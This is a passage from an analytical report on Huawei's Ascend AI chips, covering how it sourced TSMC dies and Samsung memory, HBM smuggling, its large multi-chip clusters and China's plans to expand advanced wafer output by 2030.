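These samples were probably typical. TechPowerUp quotes SemiAnalysis as writing that the "vast majority" of 910Bs and 910Cs used TSMC's 7 nm process.

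### How Huawei got the parts

TSMC's statement is consistent with the teardown because Huawei did not order the dies under its own name. Epoch AI reports that Huawei bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers through Sophgo, which Epoch AI calls a shell company. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei. SemiAnalysis puts the number of dies at more than 2.9 million and considers the sale a violation of export controls. Together, the two figures imply a price of roughly $170 per die.

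The US Commerce Department added Sophgo to its Entity List in January 2025. It also investigated TSMC, which as of April 2025 faced a possible penalty of $1 billion or more.

Huawei's memory came mostly from Samsung, which had failed to win much business from Western makers of AI chips. By SemiAnalysis's count, Samsung sold 11.4 million stacks of HBM directly to Chinese customers, who passed them on to Huawei. Other suppliers and routes brought the total to 13 million. The United States announced its controls on the trade on 2 December 2024 but required full compliance only from 31 December. Between those dates, Samsung shipped 7 million stacks, more than half of the stockpile.

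Samsung and SK Hynix say they comply with export rules, and SK Hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020. The December 2024 controls did not yet apply to the stockpiled memory, although Huawei had been under separate restrictions for years.

### How long the stock lasts

Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent of the 13 million stacks went to Huawei and that 80 percent of chips survive packaging. A 910B needs four stacks and a 910C needs eight. The table tracks the stock through Huawei's production in late 2024 and 2025.

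| Step | HBM stacks |
|---|---|
| Total stockpile | 13.0 million |
| Huawei's share | 10.4 million |
| Used for 300,000 910Bs | 1.5 million |
| Used for 610,000 910Cs | 6.1 million |
| Left for 2026 | 2.8 million |

The remaining stacks are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI adds another 150,000 because some of the 910Cs made in 2025 used smuggled memory, which left more of the stock unused. The total is 430,000 chips, which would need about 4.3 million stacks. If Huawei kept using memory at its earlier pace of roughly half a million stacks a month, the stock would have run out around September 2026.

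That date depends heavily on Huawei's share of the stockpile. If the share were 70 percent instead of 80, the figure of 280,000 chips would fall to 150,000, and at 90 percent it would rise to 410,000. SemiAnalysis had expected memory to become the bottleneck earlier, by the end of 2025.

SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. With the same packaging losses, these chips would have needed between 2.5 and 2.8 million dies, so Huawei could have made all of them from the 2.9 million TSMC dies. SemiAnalysis counts some SMIC dies in its totals, but the number of chips shipped is not evidence that SMIC made any.

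Another 430,000 910Cs in 2026 would need almost 1.1 million dies, but at most about 400,000 TSMC dies would be left. If Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is right, SMIC must have made most of the dies in that year's 910Cs, unless Huawei had another foreign source. SemiAnalysis believed in 2025 that SMIC was already making dies faster than Huawei could find memory for them. A teardown of a 910C assembled in late 2026 could test whether SMIC made its dies.

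Chinese memory probably played little part in Huawei's 2025 output. SemiAnalysis wrote in September 2025 that CXMT had not yet shipped much HBM. Epoch AI estimates that about two thirds of Huawei's 2026 chips will have memory that is probably Chinese, and that those chips will provide 57 percent of the computing power. 2026 is therefore the first year in which Huawei's output mostly reflects what China can make itself, though with many foreign machines. The majority is narrow and depends on the slower memory in the 950PR being Chinese. Chips finished in 2027 will be better evidence of what China can make, because the old stock of foreign parts should be gone.

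Estimates of Chinese HBM production also vary widely. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* gives a rough estimate that China can make enough in 2026 for about 600,000 chips with eight stacks each. Epoch AI's figure for Huawei is 240,000 chips with only four stacks each. If the AI Frontiers estimate is more accurate, China depends much less on foreign memory than Epoch AI's figures suggest.

### Smuggled memory

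Smuggling could keep foreign memory in Huawei's chips after the stockpile is gone. Huawei has told some customers that its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, will mostly use Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves. This comes from Stan's (2026) summary, in *HBM smuggling*, of The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea*. Customers who find their own memory take on the high price and the legal risk.

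US rules ban exports of HBM on its own, but whether HBM packaged with a processor can be exported depends on the processor. Smugglers exploit this gap, though many of the HBM stacks break on the way. The report relies on smugglers, Huawei customers and others familiar with the supply chain. TechRadar, which Stan quotes, notes that it gives no shipment volumes, seizures or company names. The report is decent evidence that the trade exists, but not of its size.

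Epoch AI estimated the volume indirectly, from the revenue that two Samsung distributors publish each month. It assumed that their unusually high sales were smuggled memory and converted the money into gigabytes at $15 per gigabyte. The distributors may have sold more for other reasons. By September 2025 SemiAnalysis, which had publicised the suspected trade, believed this route had closed, because the distributors' revenue had returned to normal.

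A broker in Shenzhen told The Information that the price of one unit of HBM3E had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. Epoch AI assumed $15 per gigabyte, or $360 for a 24-gigabyte stack, which fits the old price but not the new one. Smugglers would now deliver less than a tenth as much memory for the same money.

This makes large-scale smuggling even less plausible. Epoch AI imagined Huawei smuggling ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories could supply. That much memory would cost more than $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte, and Huawei's output would still be about 11 percent of Nvidia's. At the broker's price, the same memory would cost over $400 billion if each stack held 24 gigabytes, or around $300 billion if each held 36.

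The shortage is already raising prices for buyers. Reuters reported in September 2026 that Huawei had raised the indicated price of an Ascend 950DT card above 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000. Four smuggled stacks at $4,000 each would account for $16,000 of that. The new price is nearly twice the $20,000 that Epoch AI had assumed, at which the 950DT would have matched a $40,000 Nvidia B300 in memory bandwidth per dollar. At $37,000 it offers only about half as much.

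The price of the 910C has also risen since the start of the year, from about 90,000 to more than 110,000 yuan. Huawei probably bought much of its memory for the chip before the controls, so the increase may reflect scarcity more than Huawei's own costs.

### The Ascend 950 and the case for Chinese production

The best evidence for Chinese production is the 950's new design. Its logic dies are much smaller than the 910C's, so they can't come from the old TSMC stock. Huawei must have had them made recently, and SMIC is the obvious candidate.

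The Kirin 9030 shows that SMIC can make advanced chips for products that sell in large numbers. At the defect density in Epoch AI's phone chip example, a working Kirin takes about 200 square millimetres of silicon, and the two dies of an Ascend 950 take about 2,300. A million 950s would therefore use as much silicon as almost 12 million Kirins. Huawei sells tens of millions of phones, so that volume of Ascends is believable.

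A second hidden order from a foreign foundry is less likely but still possible. SemiAnalysis believes that Huawei also used shell companies to get network switches and a server processor from TSMC, and that TSMC made the processor on a 5 nm process, which is more advanced than the one it used for the Ascend dies.

In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) examined a 950PR with software instead of opening it. They timed how long each core took to read from different memory addresses and found two groups of cores, which matched the chip's two logic dies. This kind of test can show how a chip is organised, but not who made it. Shan and Patel also call the card's memory HBM, as Huawei's monitoring software labels it, while Epoch AI thinks it is something slower. Huawei has its own names for the memory in both versions of the 950 and has not explained where or how it is made.

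The 950 comes in many variants. Shan and Patel think this is because Huawei sorts dies and memory by quality and pairs weaker dies with weaker memory. Uneven quality would be consistent with new Chinese production lines, but the 910B also came in several variants, and TSMC made many of its dies.

In September 2026, Huawei said that its newest phone chip contained no American-made components, according to *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made components* (Amir, 2026). That claim does not rule out other foreign parts, such as the Samsung memory that the laboratory found in some phones with the previous Kirin.

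A teardown of the 950DT would be more informative than one of the 950PR, because only the 950DT is certain to need HBM. If a laboratory opened twelve 950DTs, chosen at random from different customers and production months, and found SMIC's N+3 process and Chinese HBM in every one, it could say with 95 percent confidence that at least 78 percent of all 950DTs had both. Together with a reliable count of several hundred thousand shipped, that would show that Huawei makes AI chips in China in large numbers. Samsung HBM with a date code from 2025 or later would point to smuggling, since Samsung would have made it after the controls took effect.

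## Linking many weaker chips into one system

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 has about 1.7 times the computing power of the 72-chip rack Nvidia launched in late 2024, but it uses more than five times as many chips and four times as much electricity. Its successor, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, entered commercial service in September 2026 with 1,024 chips, an eighth of the number Huawei had promised.

### Why twice the chips give less than twice the power

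When a company trains a model on many chips, each chip does part of the calculation, and they must combine their results before the next step. Suppose a step takes one chip 1,000 seconds, and exchanging results takes one second however many chips there are. A hundred chips finish in 11 seconds, about 91 times as fast as one chip. A thousand chips take 2 seconds, which is 500 times as fast. Ten thousand take 1.1 seconds, which is less than twice as fast as a thousand.

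Developers reduce the waiting by exchanging some results while the chips are still calculating, but they can't eliminate it. 陈 (2026) reports in *一文看懂昇腾超节点* that Huawei simulated clusters of 100,000 chips and found that communication could take more than 40 percent of training time. The chips often did less than 30 percent of the useful work they theoretically could. Huawei sells equipment meant to solve this problem, so it has an interest in making the problem look large.

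Using weaker chips increases communication overhead because a company needs more of them. Matching the 8-bit speed of 10,000 Nvidia B300s would take 45,000 to 50,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s, even without that overhead.

A system with more chips also breaks down more often. When Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model on 16,000 chips, the run stopped 419 times in 54 days, or about eight times a day, according to *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* (陶, 2026). At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour.

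### Nvidia's small domain and Huawei's large ones

Both companies reduce the waiting with scale-up domains, which are groups of chips joined by much faster links than those in the rest of the data centre. Chinese companies usually call such a domain a supernode. In a white paper published in July 2026, 38 Chinese organisations added the condition that a supernode's chips share one system of memory addresses, which lets a chip read another chip's memory almost as if it were its own.

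| System | Chips | What each chip can send | Can all chips communicate at full speed at once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia rack, Blackwell | 72 | 0.9 TB/s | Yes |
| Nvidia rack, Rubin | 72 | 1.8 TB/s | Yes |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.4 TB/s | Yes |
| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD, full size | 8,192 | 1.0 TB/s | No |

Nvidia keeps its domain inside one rack, where short copper cables are enough. Copper carries data quickly, but Xu said in the 2025 keynote that it can connect two cabinets at most, so larger domains need optical links, which turn electrical signals into light and back.

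The CloudMatrix 384 fills 16 racks. Twelve hold 32 chips each, and the other four hold the switches that connect the chips (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025, *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*). The system needs 6,912 optical modules, or 18 per chip. If 1 percent of them failed each year, one would fail about every five days.

Nvidia also announced a 256-chip system with optical links in 2022, but never put it into production because it was too expensive, used too much power and was unreliable. Nvidia now plans to link 576 chips in 2028, with copper links inside each rack and optical ones between racks.

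Huawei can connect 384 chips so that each communicates with every other at full speed. It can't do this with 8,192, so it arranges the full-size SuperPoD in a hierarchy. Epoch AI describes 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod of 1,024 chips, and eight pods joined by another layer of switches. Data for a neighbouring chip takes a short, fast route, while data for a distant pod passes through links that many other chips are using.

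The SuperPoD's figure of 1 terabyte per second is therefore only the rate at which each chip can send data into the network. If the links between pods could carry a quarter of the chips' combined traffic, each chip would get 250 gigabytes per second when all of them were sending to other pods at once. Huawei hasn't published the actual fraction.

Xu's comparisons with Nvidia don't help much here. He said the SuperPoD would have 62 times the interconnect bandwidth of Nvidia's Rubin rack, but that total is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip's link. The SuperPoD would have 114 times as many chips, so its bandwidth per chip would be only a little over half of Nvidia's. Xu also promised 6.7 times the computing power of the Rubin rack, which means seven Nvidia racks would match a Huawei system that has 160 cabinets and covers 1,000 square metres.

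Location-dependent speed isn't always a serious weakness. Google links up to 9,216 of its own AI chips in a network where speed also depends on distance. Large domains suit mixture-of-experts models, which contain many smaller networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Spreading the experts over more chips gives each chip less to store and calculate. The chips then exchange a huge number of very small messages, so each link's bandwidth matters less than how quickly the chips can send and receive messages. The software still has to keep the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips.

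### One CloudMatrix against one Nvidia rack

Patel and colleagues found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 used 4.1 times as much power as Nvidia's GB200 rack. The kilowatt figures below assume that the Nvidia rack draws 140 kilowatts.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia GB200 rack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| 16-bit computing power | 300 petaflops | 180 petaflops | 1.7 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 49 TB | 14 TB | 3.6 |
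| Electricity | 570 kW | 140 kW | 4.1 |
| Electricity per petaflop | 1.9 kW | 0.8 kW | 2.5 |

The Tom's Hardware article *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives a slightly lower figure, 2.3 times as much power per operation.

The comparison favors Huawei because it uses 16-bit numbers. Nvidia's chips are twice as fast at 8 bits, which brings the rack to 360 petaflops. The Ascend 910C is no faster at 8 bits, so the CloudMatrix stays at 300. For a model that works well at 8 bits, Huawei's system is slower and uses almost five times as much electricity per operation.

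Even so, the extra electricity is cheap compared with the chips. Enough Nvidia racks to provide 300 petaflops at 16 bits would draw about 230 kilowatts, so a CloudMatrix uses roughly 340 kilowatts more. Running all year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about $240,000. At the recent price of 110,000 yuan per 910C, the system's 384 chips cost a little over $6 million, so the extra electricity costs about 4 percent of the chips' price each year. Halving the price of electricity would save only about 2 percent of the chips' price a year, so cheap power is a minor advantage for Huawei.

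Plentiful power matters more. A 100-megawatt connection could run 52,000 petaflops of CloudMatrix systems or 129,000 petaflops of Nvidia racks, excluding cooling. A company that has to wait years for a larger grid connection would lose 60 percent of its potential computing power by choosing Huawei. The loss is far smaller for a company that can get more power but not more Nvidia chips.

Patel and colleagues argue that China is in the second position, because since 2011 it has added generating capacity equal to that of the entire American grid. If each of the 1.5 million Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects for 2026 drew about 1.5 kilowatts, as a chip in a CloudMatrix does, they would need 2.2 gigawatts. That is very little for a country building power plants this fast, though individual cities may still have trouble supplying a large data centre.

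Huawei is also trying to reduce the power its optical links use. Its next system, the Atlas 960E, uses new components that turn electrical signals into light a few centimetres from the chip. Huawei (2026) says that 5,500 of them replace 48,000 ordinary optical modules and save more than 550 kilowatts, or about 134 watts per chip. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) gives the number of replaced modules as 40,000.

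### Has the SuperPoD shipped?

Xu promised a system of up to 8,192 chips in the fourth quarter of 2026. Huawei first showed a smaller version in public at a Shanghai conference in July. It had 1,024 chips in 16 computing cabinets, according to 凤凰网科技's *华为昇腾950超节点真机亮相WAIC 2026，1024卡集群部署* (2026), which still gave 8,192 as the maximum.

Huawei's cloud business scheduled the system's launch in China for 30 September, again with 1,024 chips, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) reports that the service opened to overseas customers on 30 November.

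Epoch AI describes a design in which 1,024 chips make up one pod, so the machines in service don't need the extra layer of switches that joins eight pods. That layer is the most difficult part of the network. There was no report of a full 8,192-chip system in use by early December, although Huawei's deadline is the end of the month.

The next generation also starts smaller than Huawei had planned. In 2025 Xu announced an Atlas 960 SuperPoD with 15,488 chips for late 2027. The Atlas 960E links 4,096, which Xinhua's *中 화웨이, 차세대 AI 컴퓨팅 인프라 '성텅960슈퍼팟' 공개* (2026) compares with an existing maximum of 1,024. Huawei doesn't seem to have dropped the larger system, since *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) still mentions clusters of 15,488 chips. The 960E may be more practical. Its chips are twice as fast as the 950, so 4,096 of them provide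 the 8,000 petaflops that Xu had promised from 8,192 of the 950 chips.

The older 384-chip system has sold steadily. Huawei had deployed more than 300 by September 2025, more than 750 by July 2026 and more than 1,000 by September 2026. If all of them were full size, they would contain at least 384,000 chips, perhaps a third of all the 910Cs Huawei has made.

Other Chinese companies have followed with smaller systems. *华为昇腾384超节点商用超750套，950超节点“接棒”* (李, 2026) lists a 512-chip system from Baidu, a 128-chip system from Alibaba and one that the equipment maker ZTE built with the chip designers Biren and MetaX.

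### Training and running models on Chinese chips

The best-known attempt to train a leading model on Ascend chips failed. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Low chip speed alone would only have delayed the run, so the failure suggests problems with software, reliability or the links between chips.

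Later results are better, though nearly all of them come from companies with something to sell.

| Model | Job | Hardware | Whose account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R2 | Training | Ascend, then Nvidia after the failure | Epoch AI |
| Zhipu's GLM-Image, January 2026 | Training | Huawei Ascend only | Zhipu |
| An unnamed leading model | Training | Huawei's 384-chip system | Huawei |
| Alibaba's next Qwen | Training | Alibaba's T-Head chips | Alibaba |
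| DeepSeek R1 | Inference | CloudMatrix 384 | Huawei |
| MiniMax M4 | Inference | Ascend 950DT | MiniMax |

Zhipu trained its image-generation model, GLM-Image, from start to finish on Huawei hardware. But GLM-Image is far smaller than the leading language models, so training it demands much less of the links between chips.

In July 2026, four months before Alibaba's statement about Qwen, Huawei said that its 384-chip system was the only Chinese supernode to have trained a state-of-the-art model. Huawei didn't name the model, so outsiders can't check how good it was or how many chips it took to train.

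That fits the headline of Li (2026), *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*. Chinese chips can make up most of the market while Nvidia's do most of the hardest training, because companies can move inference to domestic chips and keep their Nvidia chips to train new models.

Inference is the easier test. In a research paper, Huawei reported that the CloudMatrix generated 1.29 tokens per second from DeepSeek R1 for every trillion operations per second of theoretical speed, which it said was more efficient than Nvidia's chips, according to Tom's Hardware. Dividing by theoretical speed favours Huawei because generating answers depends mainly on memory bandwidth, and the 910C has nearly as much bandwidth as an Nvidia H100 but less calculating speed. A Huawei scientist said the paper was meant to build confidence in Chinese chips.

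### CANN and CUDA

A developer usually writes a model in a general framework such as PyTorch. The chipmaker's software then has to translate each operation into instructions for the chip, divide the work, and move data in time to keep the chips from sitting idle. Nvidia's software for this is CUDA. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018.

If CANN lacks a fast version of an operation, the model may still run, but slowly, until someone writes the missing code by hand. A fault that appears only when thousands of chips work together is even harder to fix, because engineers need that many chips to reproduce it. Nvidia has had years of help from leading AI companies, which push its chips to their limits and report what breaks.

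Huawei is trying to get the same kind of help by opening its code. In 2025, Xu promised to publish most of CANN by the end of that year, but he promised only open interfaces for the compiler, which turns programs into chip instructions. Huawei said in a press release in early 2026 that CANN was fully open source and supported PyTorch and other common tools. By July, the project had more than 12 million lines of public code and over 3,500 active developers a month, according to 凤凰网科技.

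Export controls may help CANN in the long run. Chinese AI companies that can't get enough Nvidia chips have a strong reason to make Ascend work, and Huawei can fix the problems they find. Epoch AI thinks this could improve the real performance of Huawei's chips faster than their specifications, but it still puts CANN years behind CUDA and notes that Chinese laboratories continue to choose Nvidia when they can.

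### State-backed computing centres

Local governments, state-owned telecom operators and other state companies have built many of China's "intelligent computing centres", which rent AI computing power to businesses and researchers. In July 2025 Reuters reported, citing two unnamed sources, that China's thousands of data centres backed by local governments used only 20 to 30 percent of their capacity. Not all of these centres were for AI. The government was planning a national network to sell the unused computing power.

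This percentage is the share of a data centre's capacity that customers are using, whereas the 30 percent in Huawei's simulations is the share of their theoretical speed that chips reach while busy. The two percentages multiply, so if customers use a quarter of a centre's chips and those chips reach 30 percent of their theoretical speed, the centre delivers 7.5 percent of what its specifications suggest.

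Mixed hardware is one cause of idle capacity. Some centres bought Nvidia chips and others bought Huawei's or those of smaller Chinese designers, and software for one often doesn't run well on another. For a customer who wants to train a model, a centre with 2,000 chips split evenly among four kinds is more like four centres with 500 chips each. A national network can send small jobs to whichever centre has room, but it can't combine chips in different centres into a fast domain.

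Location also matters. Since 2022 the central government has encouraged data centres in western provinces, where power is cheap, to serve customers in the east. A signal takes about 20 milliseconds to travel 2,000 kilometres through optical fibre and back. This delay hardly matters for training or for most chatbots, but it does for services that have to respond almost instantly. Remote centres would suit training best, but training needs large numbers of identical chips, and many local projects are too small to provide them.

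Idle centres are therefore poor evidence that China had enough AI chips in 2025. Local governments had bought many chips, but they were too few, too varied or too far away to serve the customers who needed them most. The situation has probably changed. The 910C was sold out in China in August 2026, according to *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026). Reuters also reported that in late 2025 the government told new data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. This rules out Nvidia chips in those centres, but a centre can still combine chips from several Chinese designers.

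Newer projects are larger. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) describes the Dawning 8000, from the server maker Sugon, as the first domestically produced cluster of 100,000 AI cards. It debuted as a wall of server racks at the Shanghai conference in July, but the display doesn't show that 100,000 cards are running together anywhere.

### The number of systems Huawei can build

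The New York Times article said the basic difficulty with this strategy is that a cluster needs more chips if they are weaker, and China can't make enough. Huawei says its SuperPoDs can form clusters of up to 500,000 chips. A single cluster of that size would take a third of Huawei's estimated production for 2026.

Using the most generous assumptions about Huawei's output, McGuire calculated that the company could build fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems and about 600 full-size SuperPoDs by 2027, compared with almost 300,000 Nvidia racks.

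Epoch AI's later estimates for 2026 are lower still. It expects about 320,000 950DTs this year, the chip Xu said the full SuperPoD would use. That would be enough for 39 SuperPoDs of 8,192 chips each, which together would have as much 8-bit computing power as about 260 of Nvidia's Rubin racks. Nvidia's expected output of 5.9 million chips in 2026 would fill about 82,000 racks.

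## The plans to multiply advanced chip output by 2030

Nikkei Asia reported on 25 February 2026 that China wants to raise its output of advanced chips from fewer than 20,000 wafers to 100,000 within one to two years, and to add another 500,000 wafers of capacity by 2030. "Advanced" means chips that perform like 7 nm or 5 nm ones, the kind required for Huawei's Ascend processors.

Two unnamed people gave Nikkei the first target, and only one of them mentioned the second. Nikkei doesn't say whether the figures are per month, but Tom's Hardware treats them as monthly in *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years*. That is almost certainly right, because 20,000 wafers a year would make only about 6 million phone chips, and Huawei sells tens of millions of phones.

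The second target is very large. SMIC's entire capacity, including its oldest processes, is equivalent to roughly 500,000 wafers of 300 mm a month. TSMC produces about 1.3 million wafers a month across all its processes, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

Both figures are goals, and forecasts are more cautious. *China chip profits jump 18.5-fold on AI demand* (Li, 2026) reports a forecast that China will be 66 percent self-sufficient in advanced chips by 2035, five years after the target date. Nikkei's sources also thought even a drastic increase in output would probably not meet all of China's demand.

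### Who would make the wafers

SMIC leads the effort. It developed its 7 nm production in Shanghai and has been copying it to its plants in Beijing. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC planned to double its 7 nm capacity in 2026, according to The Standard's *News of SMICs bid to double 7 nm chip production*.

Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, used to focus on older kinds of chips. Three people told Nikkei that it joined the effort because central and local governments wanted the country's main chipmakers to help. Reuters' *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive* (2026), also citing unnamed sources, reports that Huali, the group's contract manufacturing business, began 7 nm research in 2025 at Fab 6, a Shanghai factory that makes 22 and 28 nm chips. It adds that Huawei worked with Huali on the process, with support from Chinese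 equipment suppliers including the Huawei-backed SiCarrier.

Two companies with links to Huawei are preparing for advanced chip production in southern China. PengXinWei does research for Huawei's chip development and runs pilot lines. Dongguan Guangmao, founded in late 2023 with support from Huawei and the city of Dongguan, aims to make chips more advanced than 10 nm.

The companies have confirmed very little of this. SMIC, Hua Hong and Huawei did not respond to Nikkei's questions. The Financial Times also reported that three plants dedicated to Huawei could together produce more than SMIC's comparable lines, but Huawei told the newspaper it had no plans for its own plants. SemiAnalysis believes Huawei owns and operates the three plants. Huawei's denial could be true if other companies legally own them, even though they make chips only for Huawei.

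In February 2026, SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said he expected the company's monthly capacity to grow by around 40,000 wafers of 300 mm during the year. That figure covers all of SMIC's processes, and Zhao did not say how much of the increase would be for advanced chips.

### The disputed starting point

SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that SMIC alone would have capacity for 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of that year, and called the estimate conservative. If that is right, SMIC already had more than twice Nikkei's figure for the whole country, and reaching 100,000 wafers a month would mean roughly doubling capacity rather than increasing it fivefold.

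The investment bank UBS wrote that the "combined capacity expansion" of China's advanced factories could be 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, compared with 30,000 to 50,000 in 2025. Tom's Hardware takes these figures as totals and thinks they include 22 and 28 nm chips. But "expansion" could mean the capacity that factories add each year. That reading fits better with a target UBS had heard of, 150,000 to 160,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027, because if the 2026 figure were a total, China would have to add capacity for at least 90,000 wafers a month in 2027 alone.

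An older Morgan Stanley forecast looks much lower because it covers only wafers for AI chips. Zafar reports in *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* that the bank expected SMIC to make at most 18,000 of these wafers a month by 2027.

| Wafers per month | Date | What the figure covers | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20,000 | Early 2026 | Advanced chips, all of China | Unnamed sources, Nikkei Asia |
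| 45,000 | End of 2025 | 7 nm and below, SMIC only | Estimate, SemiAnalysis |
| 60,000 | 2026 | 7 nm and below, SMIC only | Forecast, SemiAnalysis |
| 80,000 | 2027 | 7 nm and below, SMIC only | Forecast, SemiAnalysis |
| 50,000–60,000 | 2026 | "Advanced" factories, as a total or an increase | Forecast, UBS |
| 18,000 at most | 2027 | AI chips only, SMIC only | Forecast, Morgan Stanley |
| 100,000 | 2027 or early 2028 | Advanced chips, all of China | Target, Nikkei Asia |
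| 150,000–160,000 | End of 2027 | "Advanced" factories | Target, UBS |

The estimates may differ partly because Nikkei's 20,000 refers to output, while SemiAnalysis estimates capacity, or how many wafers SMIC's lines could process. A new line can count as capacity for months before it produces much.

### From wafers to AI chips

A wafer holds 143 dies of 400 square millimetres each. At a yield of 35 percent and two dies per chip, it gives about 25 of Huawei's Ascend 950s.

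20,000 wafers × 12 months × 25 chips = 6 million chips a year

At 100,000 wafers a month, China could make 30 million Ascend 950s a year. On paper, they would have the computing power of about 15 million Nvidia H100s, roughly two thirds of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2026. But the calculation assumes that every advanced wafer goes to AI chips and that Huawei can get everything else it needs. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 production at about 1.5 million chips.

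Less favourable assumptions greatly lower the result for 20,000 wafers. If half the wafers go to phone chips and other products, the rest are enough for 3 million AI chips. If the yield is also 17 percent, the low end of the estimates for dies of this size, the number drops to about 1.5 million. If a fifth of those fail in packaging, 1.2 million are left, which is fewer than Epoch AI's estimate even with unlimited memory.

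The starting figure therefore affects what the expansion could achieve. If Huawei has 45,000 wafers or more, it has plenty of logic dies and is limited by memory, as Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis believe. New logic factories would then add few AI chips until China makes more high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei has fewer than 20,000 wafers and poor yields, it would be short of logic dies too.

One way to test the estimates is to work out how many wafers Huawei's known products need. The table assumes that Huawei uses 50 million phone chips of 137 square millimetres a year. For AI chips, it uses Epoch AI's 2026 estimates, subtracts the dies left over from TSMC, and assumes that a fifth of chips fail in packaging. The two columns use yields at or near the highest and lowest that fit the published estimates for Ascend dies.

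| Product | Wafers per month, better yields | Wafers per month, worse yields |
|---|---|---|
| Phone chips | 13,000 | 17,000 |
| Ascend 950 | 4,500 | 9,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 4,000 | 14,000 |
| Total | 21,500 | 40,000 |

Chips from Alibaba, Cambricon and other designers would add a few thousand wafers a month, so SMIC probably processed more than 20,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. The 60,000 that SemiAnalysis forecast for the year is hard to believe unless yields are even worse or much of the capacity is idle, which would be odd when fifteen designers are competing for it. The figure seems most likely to be between 25,000 and 45,000, though it would be lower if Huawei sells fewer phones with advanced chips than the table assumes.

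Phone chips use more wafers than either Ascend model in both columns, though at the worse yields the two Ascends together need more. SemiAnalysis explained in 2025 that phone chips made better business sense for SMIC because small dies yield much better. A wafer gives about 320 working phone chips but only seven 910Cs. At the recent price of 110,000 yuan each, the 910Cs bring in about $115,000, so each phone chip has to add only $360 to Huawei's sales to match them. A wafer of 950s gives 25 chips, which bring in $500,000 at $20,000 each, so each phone chip would have to add more than $1,500. Huawei now has a strong reason to move wafers from phones to AI, as long as it can find memory for the extra chips.

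SemiAnalysis argued that China could manage such a shift because Xiaomi and Oppo, two other Chinese phone makers, could still get their chips from TSMC. The American rule of November 2026 on foreign foundries makes it harder for them to do so, and phone chips may now take up more of SMIC's capacity.

### What the expansion needs

Lithography would be a much bigger obstacle to the 2030 target than to the first one. If each advanced wafer needs 40 exposures on an immersion machine, and each machine makes 200 exposures an hour and runs 80 percent of the time, one machine can handle about 2,900 wafers a month. China would then need about 28 more machines to add 80,000 wafers a month, and about 175 to add 500,000.

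Chinese factories might be able to get 28 machines. SemiAnalysis wrote in 2025 that ASML's older NXT:1980 machines could make 7 nm-class chips and that ASML could still sell them to China, even to some SMIC sites. But 175 machines is more than the 130 immersion machines ASML expected to ship to all customers in 2026, and seven times as many as the Chinese manufacturer Aishengna planned to make in 2026 and 2027 combined. Factories would need more machines if denser processes required more exposures per wafer.

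A production line also can't run until it has all its other machines. SMIC bought some key machines early, but Zhao said in February that it might not yet have bought the equipment to go with them, so they might not form production lines in 2026. Waits have grown since then. SMIC said in November that some equipment orders now take more than 24 months to arrive, according to *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027* (Pan and Baptista, 2026). If SMIC ordered such equipment in November 2026, it would arrive too late for the 100,000 target, so the target depends on equipment that Chinese factories already own or have on order.

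The United States has tried to stop Hua Hong from getting that equipment. In April 2026 the Commerce Department ordered several toolmakers to halt some shipments to two Hua Hong sites, according to The Standard's *US orders chip equipment companies to halt some shipments*. The toolmakers reportedly included Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA. BTW Media names the sites as Fab 6 and Fab 8A, which was still under construction.

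Stockpiling weakens the effect of such orders. Japan and the Netherlands often match American controls only months later, if at all, and SemiAnalysis describes Chinese companies rushing to buy years' worth of machines in the meantime. It estimates that Huawei's network of factories spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making the network the world's fourth-largest buyer.

New factories also need engineers who know the process. The technology site 電腦王阿達 reports that SMIC has been ordered to license its N+2 and N+3 processes to other Chinese factories, but doesn't identify who gave the orders. A licence could save a company like Hua Hong years of development, but the company would probably need SMIC's engineers to help adapt the processes, and they are busy with SMIC's own expansion.

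Finding customers is the easiest part of the plans. Zhao said the industry expects a severe capacity shortage in 2027, lasting until the middle or second half of 2028 (Ma, 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles*).

### Progress by the end of 2026

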